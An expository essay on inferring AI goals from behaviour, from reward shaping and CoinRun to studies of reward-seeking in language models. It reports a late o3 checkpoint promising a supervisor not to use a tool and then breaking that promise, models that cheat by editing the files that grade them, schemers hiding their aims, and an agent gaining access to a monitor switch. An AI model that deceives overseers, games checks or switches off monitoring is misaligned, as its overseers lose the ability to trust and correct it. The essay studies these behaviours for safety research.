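Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, other than multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment. For instance, a bonus of 3 for entering B with no penalty for leaving could make an agent walk in and out of B forever. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential.

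The 4 points for reaching B should draw a beginner there sooner, but different starting estimates of what each action is worth can have the same effect. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, a learner that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with estimates raised or lowered according to the potential. For a broad category of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably throughout. An observer who watches the agent learn without knowing its starting estimates therefore can't tell a difference in reward from a difference in those estimates.

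### What the tie depends on

The cancellation relies on three conditions, and breaking any of them gives an experimenter a way to separate the two rewards.

If a run can end at B, the agent keeps the bonus of 3. The new reward then gives 4 points for the B route and 2 for the C route. The B route is still worth 1 under the original reward, so the two agents would take different routes.

Changing the agent's patience can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose each step of delay now cuts a reward's value to the agent by 30%, but the numbers in the table stay the same. Under the original reward, the B route is worth 1 and the C route is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the agent goes through C. Under the new reward, the B route is worth 4 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.9, so the agent goes through B.

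The remaining condition is that the reward depends on the move from one state to another. Suppose it depends on the action instead, so that turning left at A earns the same reward wherever it leads. In the original layout, turning left leads to B, and both reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. Now change the layout so that turning left leads straight to the end. Turning left then gives 1 under the original reward function and 4 under the new one, with no later penalty, while the route through C still gives 2. An agent with the original reward function therefore turns right, and an agent with the new one turns left. Whether a new layout can tell the two goals apart thus depends on whether we allow goals to be about actions or only about moves between states.

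Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions in this way, which partly explains why they can recover so much. They study agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. For such an agent, watching a single environment leaves the value of each state (the total reward the agent expects from there on) completely open. An observer can pick any values v and find a reward that fits:

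reward for action a in state s = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random its choices are. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The agent's choices supply only 30 independent frequencies, three per state, because the four frequencies in each state must add up to 100%. Ten numbers remain free, one for each state.

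An agent's goal is hard to infer from its choices because each choice can reflect both what the agent gets now and what it expects later. Someone who takes a badly paid job may enjoy the work or may expect it to lead to a better job. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, separates these motives and determines the reward up to an added constant. This includes the reward's scale, because an agent whose randomness is known picks a much better option more reliably than a slightly better one. The proof assumes that the observer knows the randomness, the discount rates and the environments exactly, and that the reward was the same both times.

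Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, return to rewards that depend on the whole move, including where it ends. Observing the same kind of imperfect agent in one environment cannot rule out potential shaping or show how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to square P or square Q with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either square has the same average as a reward of 2 for P and nothing for Q, so the agent acts the same way under both. If P becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the averages become 1 and 1.8, and the two rewards may lead to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose consequences change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly could imply any average in the new one. A goal inferred in one environment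 can therefore be good enough to imitate the agent there but useless for predicting its behaviour in another.

They also show that comparisons between parts of routes remove the shaping ambiguity. Suppose a judge makes these comparisons, picking each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a common model of human error. Asked to compare moving from A to B with moving from A to C, a judge with the original reward picks B about 73% of the time, and one with the new reward about 98%. With enough such comparisons, we can identify the reward for every possible move. But this result depends on the exact form of the errors, and on the judge's comparisons following the same reward as the agent's actions. All of these results also require a known rule that turns rewards into choices, since otherwise an agent that minimises the opposite reward would fit just as well.

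### The coin and the end of the level

The mathematics describes agents whose rewards are definite but hidden from the observer. With a trained network, we instead know the reward it received in training and want to know what it learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so the same moves served both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end".

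The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This rules out the coin as its main goal. The coin may still have influenced the agent, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

This test did not rule out either "move right" or "reach the wall", so the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The character passed through it all 114 times that it got there. During training, a separate part of the system, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. The critic's estimates therefore suggested that the goal was to reach the wall, while the character's behaviour suggested that it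 was to move right. It may have been a mistake to look for a single goal for the whole system.

In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. Nobody could have learned this from the training mazes, but the weights didn't change between training and test, so they already determined how the agent would respond to a gem, as the epistemic reading requires.

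Langosco and colleagues compare such cases to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. As one would expect, agents trained on more varied levels were much more likely to go for the coin, even when it was placed at random in just 2% of those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a different algorithm learned to pursue the coin after further practice, without rewards, on levels with misplaced coins. These results show how to train a different agent, but we can learn more about the original agent's goal only by testing that agent.

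### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The candidate goals for a language model are similar to the assistant's, which might be to help users or to get high ratings. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores the model's answers, so the goals lead to different behavior only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend.

The obvious way to test whether a model is seeking reward or serving its users is to tell it that the grader and the users want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that models often recognise this as a test. One model sided with the users, which looked like loyalty to them, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.

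The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training. For each claim they wanted a model to believe, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated it as true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. If the model gives more weight to the grader's preference than to the users', each copy should tend to write in the style it believes the grader likes.

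Earlier trials showed why the documents had to set two authorities against each other. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style. If the documents don't set the grader against the users, a model might similarly follow the grader only because it assumes the users want the same thing.

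To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. Swapping the grader's and users' conflicting preferences, for example, changed the grader-pleasing model's style by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the unmodified model already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users. This seems plausible, but it suggests that changes in the measurement are more reliable than its absolute level.

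In the main experiment, the researchers looked for such a change across four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, which counts against the simplest alternative, that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run.

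Another test gave the model a reason to lie. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could only complete its task by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest answer. It made the promise and broke it.

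A general commitment to honesty can't explain the late checkpoint's good behaviour on this task, because changing its beliefs about the grader mostly removed that behaviour. Obedience to leadership wasn't its dominant motive here either, since it mostly kept its promise when it believed that leadership wanted the task finished. But these numbers don't show that the grader matters more to it than everything else. The researchers compared only a few authorities, and something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have had a stronger influence. Training on the documents could also have changed the model in unintended ways, which the researchers didn't check for broadly.

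### Goals and habits that researchers put there

Researchers can also test their methods on a model whose objective they have chosen and hidden, since they can then tell whether an audit has found it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic documents to give models beliefs about what reward models (networks that score answers in training) rate highly, and the models then acted on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as closely related to their own method.

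Finding a planted objective shows that the method's answer is not always the same regardless of the model's objective. It is weaker evidence that the method would find an objective that arose without being planted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the small amount of training behind their three test models produced surface patterns more than deep preferences. A test could classify both a model that habitually agrees with users and a model that aims to please them as user-pleasing, unless it includes cases where agreeing would displease the user.

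An experiment on two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to such a test. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks had taught both models to cheat by editing the files that check their work. One explanation is a narrow habit of editing those files, and another is a general tendency to do whatever scores well. The documents about coding style never mentioned this way of cheating, so a narrow habit gives no reason to expect the models to follow the grader's taste in code. Yet on one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. The narrow habit is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation for gpt-oss-120b, and the evidence against it is weaker for Kimi.

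Interventions inside a model can add to this evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally even when it doesn't mention them. Pushing the activations against this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model uses the representation, but it doesn't show what the model uses it for.

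None of these tests distinguishes a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. A model of the second kind might, for example, expect low scores to lead to more training that would change it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since both respond to beliefs about what the grader rewards. But they point out that the second kind has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about. An experimenter could try to convince the model that its grader has no such influence, using another set of documents in which the grader still scores every answer but nobody uses the scores. If the model then stopped following the grader's preferences, this would be evidence that it had wanted approval for the sake of something else.

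## When two goals fit everything a network does, is the difference only notation?

Some pairs of goal ascriptions would fit a system's choices equally well even if an experimenter could put the system in every possible situation and record every choice. In the simplest case, one utility function is the other with every number doubled, and nobody would call that a disagreement about what the system wants. Other pairs look much more like disagreements, because one ascription seems to include likes or beliefs that the other rules out.

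### The same total in different instalments

Potential-based shaping can seem to change what an agent likes without changing any of its choices. In the earlier example, one reward function gave 1 point for reaching B, while the other gave 4 points and took back 3 when the agent left B.

In accounting, a shop can record a sale when the customer orders or when the money arrives. The two methods may give different profits for March and for April but the same profit for both months together, so an owner who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. If an agent uses rewards only to compare whole routes, the original and shaped rewards are like these two sets of books. The shaping formula converts each step's reward from one version to the other and back, so there is no remaining disagreement between them.

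A difference between the two goals does remain if a run can end at B, because the agent then keeps all 4 points. A defender of the 4-point ascription could add that the agent loses 3 points if the run ends there. This restores the tie only by giving up the claim that reaching B is worth 4 points whatever happens next.

### Seeking a reward or avoiding its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more troubling tie. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. A perfect planner finds the best policy, while a short-sighted one maximizes only the next reward. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't tell from it alone which planner and reward function produced it, because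 different pairs can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to 10.

Suppose an agent scores two actions at 3 and 1 and takes the action with the higher score. Now reverse the scores to −3 and −1, and suppose that the agent takes the action with the lower score. It chooses the same action as before. If we add an action worth 5, both agents switch to it, because −5 is lower than −3. In general, Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by

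(−p)(R) = p(−R)

so that (−p)(−R) = p(R). The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same policy in every environment. Biases don't separate them, because the reversed agent makes every mistake that the original makes.

With no limits on the planner, any reward function fits any policy. The planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour, in which case the agent may want nothing. Or the agent could get 1 point for each action it takes and 0 for any other, which makes it perfectly rational at every moment. Armstrong gives a shorter version of the problem in *Preferences and biases the information argument*. The claim that people are fully rational and always do what they want accounts for all human behaviour without mentioning bias.

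Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. Which is slightly shorter depends on the programming language. For example, a built-in instruction for finding the lowest number shortens the minimiser's program. Engineers switch between the two descriptions all the time, since training a network to minimise a loss of −R is the same as training it to maximise R.

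Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to reproduce such details. This part of the argument is weaker, because the contrived pairs contain a complete description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest such description might state some sensible goals and biases and derive the rest. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, though its reversed twin would be only a few symbols longer.

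In a comment on Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac compares preferences to temperature, which can be measured on a scale that runs in either direction. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, but boiling water was still hotter. On this view, "maximises R" and "minimises −R" describe the same preference on scales that run in opposite directions.

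Veedrac is right about the minus signs, but people can also use them to claim that someone consistently fails to get what she wants. That claim goes beyond notation, and no choice she makes could refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that infers a person's goals in order to serve them. If it concludes that the person with scores of 3 and 1 wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it, it will choose the action worth 1 on her behalf.

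### What fixes the sign

We can describe any unit in a network by the negative of its activation if we also reverse the sign of its outgoing weights. The rest of the network then receives the same inputs. This fails if the variable has a second role and we reverse its sign only in the first.

Suppose an agent keeps a score for each of two actions. After each trial, it moves the score of the action it took halfway towards the payoff it received, which is always 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. An agent that starts with scores of 3 and 1 and picks the higher score always takes the first action. A second agent starts with −3 and −1 and picks the lower score, so it also begins with the first action. But the payoff of 3 moves that action's score from −3 to 0, and the agent switches to the second action, whose score is still −1. To make the second agent behave like the first, we would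 also have to reverse its learning rule, so that scores move towards minus the payoff.

If a variable drives both choice and learning, we therefore can't change its sign for one role alone. Reversing every role together still makes no difference to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can include learning, so no experiment refutes the fully reversed description. But someone who says that an agent dislikes an outcome it seeks, plans for and learns to repeat seems to be using "dislikes" to mean what everyone else means by "likes".

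Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how learning can help to interpret an internal variable. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of cards could give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong grants the objection that this uncertainty doesn't really persist. For instance, watching Alice play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards would show whether she was trying to win.

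If we had only Alice's program, we might find a variable named "chance of winning" and a rule that she calls when it is below 50%. She would seem to be trying to lose. But if we renamed the variable "chance of losing", she would seem to be trying to win. Armstrong suggests in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* that the way the program updates such a variable can justify one interpretation. If the variable goes up after hands that Alice wins and down after hands that she loses, it forecasts winning, even if it is named "chance of losing".

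Whether forecasts improve with learning does not always settle what the goal is, because some forecasts are bad. Armstrong imagines Alice playing a word game in which Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin" and she guesses "New York". Her picture of how Bob associates words gets worse with every round. She could be losing on purpose, but if that picture belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she deals with him, it is more natural to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. This judgement depends on how the parts fit together, so a single variable would not be enough to support it.

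### Trading belief against desire

The poker tie depended on changing Alice's beliefs and desires together. Economists and decision theorists have studied an exact form of this trade-off. Suppose an agent values a taxi voucher that works only in the rain twice as much as one that works only in dry weather.

| Reading | Probability of rain and of dry weather | Value of a ride in rain and in dry weather | Products |
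|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers rides in the rain | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1/2 |
| The agent expects rain | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1/2 |

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the option with the largest sum of these products. A voucher for *x* rides in the rain and *y* in dry weather is worth *x* + *y*/2 on both readings, so the two readings agree about every choice between vouchers.

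Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Replace the probability p(s) of each state of the world with any other probability q(s), as long as neither is zero, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

new utility in state s = old utility × p(s)/q(s)

Multiplying by q(s) gives back the original product, so every choice stays the same. As Tsakas (2025) explains, Leonard Savage's theorem lets us infer an agent's probabilities from its choices only if we assume that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Choices alone don't show whether that assumption holds.

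The two readings of the taxi agent ascribe contradictory beliefs to it, since rain can't be both as likely as dry weather and twice as likely. Doubling a utility function creates no such contradiction. But a difference in probabilities sometimes comes from a choice of unit. Baccelli describes two currencies that trade one for one if a certain event happens, and at another rate if it doesn't. An economist who infers probabilities from bets will get different numbers depending on the currency. Whether this is troubling depends on what one takes a probability to be. Tsakas assumes that the agent has an actual belief, but notes that the analysis also suits economists who treat belief as only a parameter in a model of choice.

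Giving the agent new evidence doesn't distinguish the two readings. Suppose it hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Its odds of rain go from 1:1 to 3:1 on the first reading and from 2:1 to 6:1 on the second. Multiplying by the value of a ride in each kind of weather gives 6:1 on both. A long weather record would help only if we assumed that the agent learns well. If rain fell on half of all days for years, an agent that still expected it two days in three would be a bad forecaster, but it could make the same choices as a good forecaster who prefers rides in the rain.

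The two readings can be told apart if the agent can influence the weather. For example, it could have a voucher that works on any day and a button that makes rain 10 percentage points more likely. On the first reading, a ride is worth 1 more in the rain, so pressing the button gains 0.1 on average. On the second, a ride is worth 1.5 in any weather, so pressing the button gains nothing.

The economist Jacques Drèze had this insight in 1961. Baccelli proves that an agent's choices can determine its probabilities exactly if it has enough independent ways of influencing the states, provided that the value of an outcome doesn't also depend on which option the agent chose. He also shows that influence isn't always necessary, because an agent that judges each option by the most pessimistic of several probability estimates can reveal those estimates through ordinary choices if the estimates are varied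 enough. But if an agent maximises expected utility and can't affect the states, different combinations of probabilities and utilities still fit its choices equally well.

### Looking inside for beliefs and desires

Researchers could try to decide between the two goals by finding a part of the network that carries probability separately from value. Suppose one unit in the taxi agent seems to carry the probability of rain and another the value of a ride. Replacing the first unit's activation with one from a run with a sunny forecast should then change every decision that depends on rain, including ones about picnics. Changing the second unit's activation should affect only decisions about rides.

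The researchers would still need to interpret the first unit's scale, because an activation of 0.5 doesn't have to mean a probability of one half. They could compare that activation with the one for an event whose probability the network has learned well, such as a fair coin landing heads. If a common mechanism handles both cases and gives them the same value, this supports the reading that the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely.

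The network might also contain only the products, 1 and 1/2, which it could have learned directly from how well each voucher worked out. There would then be no answer to which belief and desire produced them, because the network would not have combined a belief with a desire.

Armstrong doubts that looking inside an agent is enough to identify its preferences, even when its parts are distinct. In *Learning human preferences*, he distinguishes knowing an agent's outputs, knowing its algorithm, and knowing what each part of the algorithm means. He draws an agent in which a "beliefs" box and a "preferences" box both receive observations and feed into a box that selects actions. The diagram fits equally well if the labels on the first two boxes are swapped. Favoring simple diagrams makes the problem worse, because in the simplest one the action selector does all the processing and the other boxes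 only pass signals along. Armstrong concludes that researchers need to add assumptions about beliefs and preferences, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

Armstrong is right that a diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't determine how its parts should be labelled. But the assumptions used to label them needn't be arbitrary. Part of what we mean by a belief is that it responds to evidence and affects many different decisions, and researchers can test whether a given part of a network does both. Armstrong notes that the number of plausible labellings falls steeply as such requirements are added. The reversed planner shows that simplicity alone can't settle the labelling, but it leaves open whether further requirements can.

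There may also be no part of the network that corresponds to its preferences. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from the whole program. Another pointed out that they can still be useful. In ice hockey, the teams switch ends after the first period. Someone who describes each team by what it wants can easily predict how the play will change, while someone who has only catalogued the players' movements has to start again. The teams' preferences are a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and they don't require a separate "preferences" part in anyone's head.

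*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an attempt to read goals directly from weights. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers failed, and the paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly. The result is a good reason for caution about reading goals from weights, but it doesn't show that the weights fail to determine the task. Running each network on examples from both tasks might have revealed which one it had learned. Sorting points into two groups is also a goal only in a weak sense.

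### Is there a goal behind the tie?

Realists about goals think that a system can have a particular goal whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. By this kind of standard, the taxi agent with separate units for probability and value could have a definite belief about rain even if no choice between vouchers revealed it. The standard is less helpful if two ascriptions fit both the representations and the behaviour. A realist must then either posit a fact that nobody could discover or accept that no fact settles which ascription is correct in this case.

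A frog snaps at flies, which are usually the small black dots it sees in its pond. Jerry Fodor insisted on an answer to whether the frog aims at flies or at small black dots. If it snapped at black pellets that an experimenter flicked past it, it would seem to be aiming at dots, but it might want flies and mistake the pellets for them. As with the taxi agent, either supposed desire fits the behavior if we adjust the supposed belief to match.

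Interpretationists hold that ascribing a goal is a way of making sense of a system, and that there is no fact about its goal beyond how well the ascription does this. Armstrong takes this view of preferences in general. He argues that people mostly agree about what others want because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. An AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says it would not be wrong. On this view, no fact settles the choice between (p, R) and (−p, −R) until someone adds assumptions about what counts as wanting.

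Veedrac objects that it would be a factual mistake to deny that Veedrac prefers a happy life to a life of agony. This is a strong reply for creatures that feel pleasure and pain, because a feeling could settle which way the scale runs. It is less helpful for a network, because researchers don't know whether the network feels anything.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a milder interpretationist position. It suggests that many similar ways of ascribing beliefs to a system may predict its behaviour equally well in the situations we care about, and that there may be no truth about which of those beliefs it really has. Asking a language model doesn't avoid the problem, because its answers are also behaviour to be interpreted. If a model produces contradictory statements and takes no actions besides producing text, it is unclear which statement should count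 as its belief.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is shorthand for patterns in behaviour. They expect an AI to learn many habits that particular contexts trigger, which people may or may not find convenient to summarise as a goal. Even an explicit score inside a system need not be its goal. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system will pick strange ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to plot against the hospital to avoid lawsuits.

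The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from a single component. But "minimises the classifier's score" and "avoids lawsuits" lead to different plans, so researchers could distinguish them by testing. Belrose and Pope say that a change in goals with no change in behaviour in any scenario would have no practical consequences. For them, a tie that no test could break is notational because goals can differ only in the behaviour they produce.

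### Ties that matter for safety

Two goal ascriptions that agree in every possible situation give the same predictions in dangerous ones, such as whether a system would disable its monitor or copy itself to another machine. Belrose and Pope's conclusion is therefore correct for anyone who only wants to predict the system.

The claim that the difference is only notation doesn't extend to goals that agree only in the situations tried so far. Belrose and Pope were arguing against the fear that AIs will become schemers, which pretend to share their developers' aims until they can safely pursue their own. A schemer and a sincere assistant may behave identically throughout training, but they would act differently once the schemer judged it safe to pursue its own aims. Belrose later explained that the case against goal realism was a fallback, and that their main argument was about whether the number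 of goals a schemer could have is evidence that schemers are likely. Treating goals as shorthand doesn't settle whether an untested system will behave like a schemer or a sincere assistant.

The taxi example, with a switched-off monitor in place of rain, shows how easily two readings that agree on only some behavior can seem to agree on all of it. On the first reading, the agent thinks the monitor is off half the time and values success twice as much when it is off. On the second, it thinks the monitor is off two-thirds of the time and values success equally either way. Both readings predict the same bets on the monitor's state, but if the agent gains access to the switch, only the first gives it a reason to turn the monitor off. Tests that never gave the agent that access would miss the one difference that mattered to its developers.

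Even when two ascriptions of goals fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well, acting on one of them can be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that is supposed to satisfy a person's preferences but could also change her behaviour through propaganda, drugs or surgery. Her behaviour afterwards fits both the account that she is rational throughout and her preferences depend on whether she has had the treatment, and the account that her preferences are unchanged and the treatment has overridden them.

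Both accounts predict everything she does, with and without the treatment. But an AI that gives the first account even a small probability may have a reason to make her pursue something very easy to provide, because it would then count her as almost completely satisfied. Watching her afterwards would not correct the AI, since she would behave just as the first account predicts.
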